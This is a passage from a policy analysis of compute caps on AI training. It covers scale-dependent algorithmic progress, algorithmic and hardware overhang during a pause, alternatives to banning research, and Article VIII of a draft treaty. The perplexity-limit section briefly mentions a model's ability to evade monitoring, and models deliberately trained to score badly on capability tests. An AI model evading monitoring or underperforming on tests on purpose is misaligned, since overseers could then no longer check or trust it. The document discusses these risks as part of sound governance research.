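With $T$ fixed, better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ however good the algorithms become.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this evidence, because the LSTM experiments stayed below about $10^{17}$ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the measured error at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, and the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at scale than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

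The study also does not cover everything that improves a model. It takes its figure for better data from other papers and excludes reasoning training. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain that, but better data can. A compute cap would not obviously stop developers from improving their data.

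### Cheap to discover, expensive to exploit

Barnett's results suggest that a cap would hardly slow research, while those of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would. Both can be right because Barnett measured the compute used to find an improvement, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how large a training run must be to benefit much from it. The experiments that produced the transformer took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in total, but its 352× efficiency gain appears only in a single run that uses about 300 times as much. A strict cap set in 2017 could have allowed researchers to discover the transformer but prevented developers from getting most of its benefit.

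A cap might also keep researchers from recognising a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits depend on scale can show only a modest gain in a small test, or even make the model worse. Epoch AI's example is reasoning training, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, applies these findings to policy. Using the first version of the MIT study, it calculates that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs grew at the historical pace, but only 155 times more efficient for runs held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The compute needed for a given performance therefore halved about every 7 months at the historical frontier and about every 13 months at fixed compute. If a dangerous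 system takes 100 times the compute of the largest legal run, as in the earlier example, efficiency gains would bring it within the cap in about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

The 13-month figure could still be too fast, because nearly all of it comes from the switch to transformers. Without that switch, the revised MIT figures leave a gain of about 10× over the six years from 2017 to 2023. This is about 1.5× a year, and at that rate the cap in the example would last about 12 years. However, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP is far larger than the tiny runs in these comparisons and almost 80 times the study's figure for the 2023 frontier, so developers would keep most of the benefit of the transformer and lose only the further growth of that benefit. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when runs stay at $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is the rate that matters most for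 such a cap.

Forethought infers that a fixed limit on training runs makes a ban on algorithmic research less necessary than MIRI assumes in its draft. MIRI relies on the compute requirement falling threefold each year, but part of that fall came from training runs getting larger. This inference is sound for pre-training. Forethought thinks the gains from later stages of training probably depend on scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

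It also infers the reverse, that a research ban works less well if compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a policy proposal, would let the largest runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. But larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a clumsy version built in 2026 might beat an LSTM by 100×, which would be hard to overlook. A research ban would therefore work best under a fixed compute cap, although it is also least needed there.

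Algorithmic progress under a cap may be faster or slower than past progress suggests. Forethought notes that if different methods become useful at different scales, an unexplored scale could offer many more of them than earlier scales did. That is a reason to set a cap below the largest runs to date, at a scale where researchers have already had years to search.

### Research that runs short of compute

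A cap could also slow research by leaving too little compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this idea as far as it will go. They forecast METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, the efficiency of algorithms $A$ improves according to

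$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the compute that developers use for experiments, $\lambda$ is how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

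If $E$ stops growing, algorithms still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. If $\beta$ is 1, a constant amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Starting from the 3.5× a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, five years at constant compute would then raise efficiency about 7×. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the gain would be about 17×. Without the freeze, it would be over 500×. On either assumption, freezing compute would prevent much of the progress that a research ban is meant to prevent.

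This result follows largely from the model's assumption that experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption is contestable and that they chose it partly for simplicity. They tested the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizon rises with training compute at a similar rate in both, but they did not measure whether algorithms improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers as an input, and a growing workforce can then keep progress going even if compute stays constant.

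How far this could go depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute. With more time to think, they might design better experiments and need fewer of them, or they might run out of ideas that they can check cheaply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should have shifted strongly towards compute. The relation they fitted is

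$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

$K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace missing compute, and if it is 0, they cannot replace it at all.

The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would mean that a compute cap does little to slow a company that can hire more researchers. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As the models grew, the cost of these experiments rose faster than wages. In this version $\sigma$ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

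The data are too limited to show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year implies nine times as much for research as for training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the estimates are so far apart that nobody can be confident it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, which would be expensive, or ask managers what they would gain from doubling their labour or their compute. A later review, *What if automating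 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), also describes the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed.

The effect also depends on what the cap limits. If research depends on experiments close to the size of the largest permitted model, a limit on the size of each run reduces the compute each experiment needs. A company with enough research compute for one experiment at $10^{26}$ FLOP could run a hundred at $10^{24}$. Limiting only individual runs could therefore let researchers run more of the experiments they need. To slow research, a cap would have to limit the total compute a company can use, including for experiments. Even then, companies might replace some of the missing labour or compute with AI systems that do research, although those systems need chips too.

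### Would scarcity redirect research?

All these studies cover a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett warns that under a strict cap, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that take little compute to develop and are useful in small models. Such methods would weaken a cap the most, because they help the small clusters that inspectors are least likely to find. A cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress overall while speeding up progress on the methods that make the cap harder to enforce.

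DeepSeek is the usual example of algorithmic progress under scarce compute. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used about 31 million hours on better chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. The comparison is rough, since the two companies used different data and hardware, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. It also doesn't show that scarcity is harmless. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's training run was also still large, and would take 16 of the same chips about 20 years.

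There is some direct evidence that small models can benefit from better algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models at two sizes, with and without various improvements. Methods that work at any scale, including a better way of encoding each word's position, gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Methods designed for large models made the small ones worse. They conclude that hardware limits might slow progress but could not stop all of it. However, 3.5× is only about one year of progress at the historical rate, and it came from methods that researchers had collected over several years.

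Past gains in small runs may understate what is possible, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to concentrate on them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute and finds that technical progress has had its largest effects in less capable models. Some of this efficiency may come from learning from larger models, which a cap would make scarcer. But if even part of it comes from better methods, a developer that could no longer buy a larger run would still have much to gain by copying its most efficient competitor.

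## Efficiency gains that build up during a pause

An authority that lowers its cap each year can keep legal AI systems about as capable as before. But the better algorithms still exist, and anyone who could train at the old scale again would get far more from the same compute. These unused gains form an algorithmic overhang. They do little harm while the cap holds, but if it ends or fails, developers could apply years of improvements within months. Some people conclude that a pause in training needs a pause in research too, and others that nobody should attempt a pause.

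### The size of the jump

Suppose that governments halt large training runs. Researchers keep working on theory, data and small models, so the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of $r$ a year. This residual rate is probably lower than the rate before the halt. After $T$ years, the governments lift the halt or the agreement collapses. A developer who then repeats the last big run, with the same number of FLOP but the new methods, gets the result of a run that is larger by

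$$\text{jump} = r^T$$

| Residual rate ($r$) | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year | 2.3× | 7.6× | 58× |
| 1.9× a year | 3.6× | 25× | 610× |
| 3× a year | 9× | 243× | 59,000× |

The historical rate is about 3× per year. The two lower rates are rough estimates for training runs that stay the same size, one without the switch to transformers and one with it. If the last run before the halt used $10^{26}$ FLOP, a run of the same size after ten years of progress at 1.5× per year would match a $5.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP run using the old methods.

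Even a partly effective restriction on research would greatly shrink the efficiency gain that builds up during a pause. Halving the exponential growth rate, from 3× a year to about 1.7×, would reduce the ten-year gain to its square root, from about 59,000× to 243×.

A constant $r$ may also be too pessimistic for a long pause. Extending the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker to a ten-year freeze on experimental compute gives a jump of roughly 14× to 53×. If algorithms kept improving at the model's starting rate of 3.5× a year, the jump would be about 276,000×.

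Without a pause, developers would probably make the same discoveries sooner and use them in larger training runs, so these gains don't imply that a pause leads to more capable AI than there would otherwise have been. The worry is that a decade of improvement could arrive in a year or less.

### Chips can pile up too

Hardware overhang is computing power that developers could use for training but don't, because the chips are idle, serve customers, or were made during the pause. Better algorithms increase what a developer gets from each FLOP, and more chips increase the number of FLOP, so the two effects multiply. If the largest possible run grows by a factor of $h$ during the pause, the total jump is $h \times r^T$. If efficiency improves by 1.5× a year for ten years, having ten times as many chips raises the jump from 58× to 580×. Governments have more control over $h$ than over $r$, since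 they can count chips and stop the construction of new chip factories.

A growing stock of chips can also weaken a pause before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that both stop advancing their AI while their compute doubles every six months. At the start, the weaker power is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed. The stronger power therefore has steadily less time to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's example, this time falls to 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

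Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and its effect could be stronger than in the model, where only compute growth shortens the window. Efficiency research, if it remained legal, would shorten the window further.

### Does this make pauses dangerous?

The case against pausing is that steady development moves in many small steps, and each gives people a chance to notice problems and adapt. A pause could replace those steps with a single large one. If the pause collapses because rivals no longer trust each other, the large step would come while they are racing.

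The hardware version of this argument is older than the current treaty proposals. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes it to people who were worried about AI. They reasoned that if the smartest systems always needed most of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once. Sam Altman used the argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's fast pace.

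Yudkowsky and Soares reply that racing would not prevent an overhang. A system that needs a large share of the world's chips might be smart enough to find algorithms that need far fewer. And if training a system takes more compute than running it, the chips used for training can run many copies once training ends. They add that Altman went on to build enormous amounts of new hardware, which is a reason to doubt his sincerity but doesn't refute the argument. Their first two points are better because they show that a sudden jump can happen without a pause.

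Algorithmic overhang might also be smaller than $r^T$, or at least slower to take effect. Developers would need time after the pause to find out which new methods work in large runs. But scale-dependent methods could work better than small tests suggested, so the lack of large tests makes the jump harder to predict but not necessarily smaller.

Governments could also end a pause gradually. Suppose efficiency has risen 58× since the last run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. A first new run of $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would then produce a system about as capable as the last one before the pause. If the authority tripled the limit every six months, developers would return to the old scale in just under two years. This would answer much of the objection, but only if the agreement survives until governments choose to end it.

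Defenders of a pause also expect it to produce better safety methods. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that first does safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken anyway, some months late. If the laboratory's compute quadruples in a year, a path that would have taken half its chips takes only an eighth of them when started a year late, which leaves more for safety research. In the model, one version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Both figures depend on assumptions about how much protection safety research provides, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured. The policy also works only if someone can make the laboratory keep to the slower schedule when it has the chips to go faster.

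Whether a pause is worth the risk depends heavily on how long it lasts and how likely it is to collapse. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Even if efficiency improved only 1.5× a year, twenty years would produce a jump of about 3,300×, so it makes sense that they would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced AI. Someone who thinks that governments cannot restrain research, and that the agreement will probably fail, could accept the same arithmetic and oppose the pause. Both conclusions are harder to support for a pause of a year or two, when the jump at the historical rate would be 3× to 9×.

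### The "dry tinder" dispute

The most detailed argument about overhang so far concerns Plan A, which would deliberately let compute grow. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, recommends this plan. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. They hold back software progress but keep building data centres. Companies may look for better algorithms if they publish them, and a consortium of governments decides which are too dangerous to use.

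Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100× by 2033 and another 100× by 2040. The fear is that this would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes this process about five times faster. By that estimate, the explosion would be $5^2 = 25$ times faster than without the build-up if the deal broke down in 2033, and $5^4 = 625$ times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

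Banned algorithms would pile up as well. Since companies would have to publish them, a government that broke the deal could apply all of them almost immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Davidson thinks this could destabilise the pause, because a government that expected a rival to cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

The speed-up figures are the weakest part of the criticism. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute slows the explosion 6×, with an 80% interval of 3.5× to 8×. Over a 10,000-fold difference in compute, that interval becomes 150× to about 4,100×, and nobody has evidence that the relation holds over such a range. A LessWrong reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs to run for a week, no number of chips will give the result on the first day. This is a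 good reason to doubt that a year could shrink to a day, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

Davidson acknowledges that how much the accumulated efficiency gains matter also depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, a faster one is hardly worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the accumulated gains could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

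Davidson had raised this problem with the AI Futures Project in comments on a draft. The project's main answer is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada under the same conditions. If either government broke the deal, the other could destroy its compute.

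Davidson doubts that this threat would work. Detecting a violation and destroying the chips might take days, and by then the cheater could have copied its new models and algorithms elsewhere. The victim might also decide not to strike, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage it from enforcing the deal. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so after mutual destruction China's compute would fall from about half of the American total to a tenth. To stop a cheater from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which could make up most of the cheater's economy by 2040.

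### Holding back chips instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability grow slowly through better software. Little potential for a sudden jump in capability would build up, because the number of chips would stay fixed and developers would use efficiency gains as they found them. This design needs no general ban on research, but it would let efficiency gains weaken the compute limit, which a research ban is meant to prevent.

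Davidson admits two large drawbacks. Very large models can reason in text that people can read, while smaller, more efficient ones may need to reason in internal numbers that people can't read, which makes them harder to check. Algorithms also leak to secret projects far more easily than chips do. Better security would help, as would favouring methods that work only in large runs or on the specialised hardware of legal projects. A commenter at Forethought was not persuaded by the essay, arguing that software progress is less predictable than hardware growth and that a new way of learning from much less data could appear at any time.

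Davidson is unsure which design is safer but would start with the limit on hardware because it is easier to reverse. Governments can build more compute later, but undoing a build-up would mean destroying valuable data centres. This is a strong argument about chips, but it doesn't apply to algorithms that have already spread.

The day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) took up the idea in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* and suggested working out a version of Plan A that limits capability mainly through compute instead of algorithms. Larsen thought this version would be easier to enforce. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on the compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithms kept improving. The AI Futures Project later called Davidson's criticism constructive in *Our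 response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

It did not adopt a complete halt. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, its members are sympathetic to one but think it would be unstable and hard to get agreement on. Soares, by contrast, thinks Plan A would probably fail as written but might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

The group's next proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is for a much shorter delay. Companies would move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, and they say governments should use that time to prepare something more durable. Companies would keep their chips, so one that returned to the 64% share in the paper's example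 could more than quadruple its compute for capability research almost at once.

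## Ways to offset algorithmic progress without banning research

A research ban would protect a compute cap by slowing the algorithmic progress that reduces how much compute a dangerous system needs. How long a cap works depends on how far it is below the danger level and how fast algorithms improve. Governments could therefore allow the research and offset its effects by repeatedly lowering the cap, starting with a lower one, stopping the supply of new chips, or limiting capability directly. At the historical rate of progress, some of these measures could replace a research ban for years. They are less reliable against a sudden jump in efficiency, and most of them eventually lead to monitoring ordinary computers.

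The calculations below reuse the earlier example, in which a dangerous system takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, each training run is capped at $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the limit outside monitored facilities is 16 H100 chips.

### Lowering the cap every year

If better algorithms divide the compute requirement by $g$ each year, an authority can offset this by dividing the cap by $g$ each year too. At 3× a year, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP has to fall to about $4 \times 10^{21}$ in five years. The limit on unmonitored chips has to fall at the same rate, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. At 10× a year, that limit reaches one chip after 14 months, and at 1.5× after nearly seven years.

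Lowering only the FLOP cap would achieve little. After five years at the threefold rate, a single unmonitored H100 could exceed the new cap in about four months, and no inspector would notice.

This schedule keeps the original hundredfold distance from the danger level. An authority could also leave the chip limit at 16 until just before such a cluster became sufficient, which would take 5.7 years at the threefold rate. Waiting would postpone the most intrusive inspections, but an error in the estimate of $g$ could then be disastrous.

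To choose each new cap, the authority needs to know how fast algorithms are improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a broad set of capability tests. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best, the authority would lower the threshold. This would catch methods that developers use in models they disclose, but not methods they keep secret. The cap also grows looser between reviews. With yearly reviews, it is up to 3× too loose at the historical rate and 10× at the faster one. Quarterly reviews would reduce these errors to 1.3× and 1.8×. The EU AI Act offers some precedent for quick revision, since it lets the European Commission update the Act's FLOP thresholds without the full approval of Parliament.

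Lowering the compute cap would restrict developers less than the size of the reduction implies. If the cap falls exactly as fast as the compute needed to reach a given capability, legal systems stay as capable as before and take less compute to train. A cap that followed the historical rate of algorithmic progress might fall too fast, though, because much of the past gain came from methods that help large runs most. The burden would be heavier for universities and small companies, which would have to register or give up chips they had bought legally.

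A cap that keeps tightening is also harder to negotiate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead expects governments to raise the compute limit in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and a government that accepted an annual reduction with no end date would give up a great deal of it.

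### Starting far below the danger level

A lower first cap gains time without yearly renegotiation, but at the threefold rate, each additional year requires a cap three times lower. To double the life of the example cap from 4.2 to 8.4 years, governments would have to lower it a hundredfold, to $10^{22}$ FLOP.

Even that would work only if they also tightened the chip limit, because 16 H100s could break the lower cap in under three weeks.

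With yearly reviews and threefold yearly progress, the margin has to absorb a factor of 3 between reviews. Allowing for one jump as large as the transformer's 7.2× raises this to about 22×, or to 72× if progress is tenfold a year. The hundredfold margin in the example covers both cases, but at the faster rate it leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for error in the estimate of the danger level, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

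Uncounted compute can also use up some of the margin. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely on distillation, reasoning training and synthetic data, which is training material that other models generate. These steps can take a lot of compute, and existing rules often fail to count it. A developer could therefore obey a cap on the final run while using far more compute to prepare for it. A broader definition of training compute would help, but inspectors would then have to work out which of a company's computing jobs contributed to which model.

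A low fixed cap would stop companies from training direct successors to their largest models but, as Finke points out, it would not freeze the capability of the AI systems it allowed. A cap that fell every year would keep that capability roughly constant.

### Stopping the supply of chips

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. They think that if the halt starts soon enough, it may delay dangerous AI by decades even without governance of existing chips or restrictions on algorithmic research, though both would help. They give no calculation for this claim.

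The halt would work by stopping the growth of hardware. If there is no legal cap, and the largest possible training run grows by a factor of $h$ a year because of new chips, a dangerous system comes within reach after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C^*/C)}{\ln g + \ln h}$$

years, where $C$ is now the largest run that anyone could carry out at the start. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast of tenfold growth in AI compute over two years, or about 3.2× a year. If the dangerous system needs 100 times the largest possible run and algorithms improve 3× a year, it comes within reach after two years. With a halt, $h$ is 1 and the wait is 4.2 years.

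That delay is useful, but it does not last decades. At the threefold rate, the halt would last twenty years only if the dangerous system needed about 3.5 billion times as much compute as the largest possible run. At 1.5× a year, it would need about 3,300 times as much.

The claim is more plausible if a shortage of chips also slows research. Extending the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker to twenty years of constant experimental compute gives a total efficiency gain of only about 26× to 183×. A dangerous system that needed 200 times the compute of the largest possible run would then stay out of reach for all twenty years. But the model treats experimental compute as the only input to research, and companies could also move chips from serving customers to experiments. The claim also predates the acceleration that Amodei attributes to AI systems doing AI research. By late 2026, a halt to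 chip production alone could not be relied on to delay dangerous systems by decades.

Shutting down the factories that make advanced AI chips would be easier to verify than most alternatives. There are dozens of these factories, and they are large, expensive and fragile. Governments could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to doing so. They think one country might impose the shutdown alone as a last resort.

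Halting advanced chip production would also disrupt the supply of phones and ordinary computers, because the same factories make their processors. Governments could let the factories keep making approved designs, but inspectors would then have to check what each one produced. A halt would not affect existing data centres, so without a separate cap, their owners could run a new algorithm on very large clusters the day they found it.

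### Limiting capability instead of compute

Because a limit on capability counts algorithmic gains automatically, $g$ would no longer matter for anyone who complied.

The leading candidate is the perplexity limit that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

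$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after the large initial stage of training.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gives one possible milestone, a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning, and expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, did not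 specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Recent data show why a measure that needs no correction for better algorithms is attractive. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A model would take eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, and about seven weeks at the new one. Larger training runs may explain part of the acceleration, but a limit on the score would apply whatever the cause. These figures also mean that a small error in setting the limit could matter a great deal.

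Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

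Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever the letter appeared.

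Even when no one games the scores, they are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the second model's log-perplexity per token is about 23% lower. Measuring log-perplexity per character would solve this problem but would not prevent deliberate gaming.

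Kaplan's remaining objection is that if governments or companies limited only pre-training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning tasks to some recent incidents. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods, as Lorica notes, so an algorithmic overhang would build up under this limit too.

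Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A measure like Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale could capture capability after training. It would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. Inspectors would also need proof that they were testing the model the company used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think secure hardware could provide this proof, but doubt that existing chips would withstand tampering by a well-resourced state.

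Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI. That seems right for companies that cooperate, but the limit would do nothing about secret projects.

### Sudden jumps and ordinary computers

| Measure | What it changes | After a sudden jump | Monitoring of consumer computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap every year | The cap falls with the compute requirement | Fails if the jump exceeds the remaining margin before the next review | Needed once the chip limit falls below one AI chip |
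| Start with a low cap | The cap begins further from the danger level | Holds if the jump is smaller than the margin | Needed later |
| Halt chip production | Hardware stops growing, and research may slow | Fails if existing clusters become sufficient | Needed once existing consumer chips are sufficient |
| Limit capability | Better algorithms no longer raise the legal limit | Holds for models that inspectors can test | Needed to find secret projects |

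A new paradigm that needed far less compute could defeat the first three measures. A perplexity limit might fail too, because a system that did not learn by predicting text might have no comparable score. Inspectors could still test finished systems, but only those they knew about.

Without such a break, the measures work best together. Suppose governments start with the hundredfold margin, stop hardware from improving, and tighten the chip limit as the danger approaches. If a good gaming computer has a tenth of the speed of an H100, it could train the example system in a year after about ten years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate, or five at the tenfold rate. People who linked many computers could do it sooner. Scher and Thiergart already warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could train a model together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres.

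Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless algorithmic progress makes the compute requirement very low. They rate the technology for monitoring these computers as not ready, since it has no working prototypes. Their plan for a halt that begins only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm therefore combines limits on compute with a ban on relevant research.

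## Research provisions in proposed agreements and laws

Most of the proposals described so far regulate chips, training runs or finished AI systems, and leave people free to look for better algorithms. The draft agreement that MIRI's researchers published in November 2025 is the main exception. It specifies the research that governments would forbid, who would decide what counts as forbidden, and what would stay legal. An earlier treaty draft, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further. The best-known US bill against superintelligence is much less clear about research.

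### What Article VIII would restrict

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make it harder to check that countries are complying. It names four kinds:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing resources it takes
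- distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the FLOP thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The hardware rules are meant to protect the inspections. A simpler manufacturing process could let many more companies make AI chips, which would then be harder to track. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide.

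An international office called the Research Controls division would class each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could go ahead if the national government monitored it and made it available to the division for review. Governments would have to stop prohibited research, including inside private companies. Article VIII contains no test for telling the two classes apart. Every member country would have a representative in the division, so a company doing controlled research would show its methods to a body that includes its rivals' governments. The draft promises confidentiality, but companies that depend on secret training methods might not trust that promise.

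Countries would also have to refrain from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. The article's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, and supplying chips or tools for it. The list is long because people can divide a project between countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each of the three governments to be responsible for stopping the part in its own country.

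It is unclear whether the ban on teaching and publishing covers private lecturers and scientific journals. The article requires governments to prevent anyone in their territory from conducting prohibited research, but the ban on teaching and publishing is worded as a rule for governments themselves. The accompanying notes suggest that governments should also stop private people from doing these things. A real treaty would have to make this explicit, because it determines whether a professor at a private university could break the law by giving a seminar.

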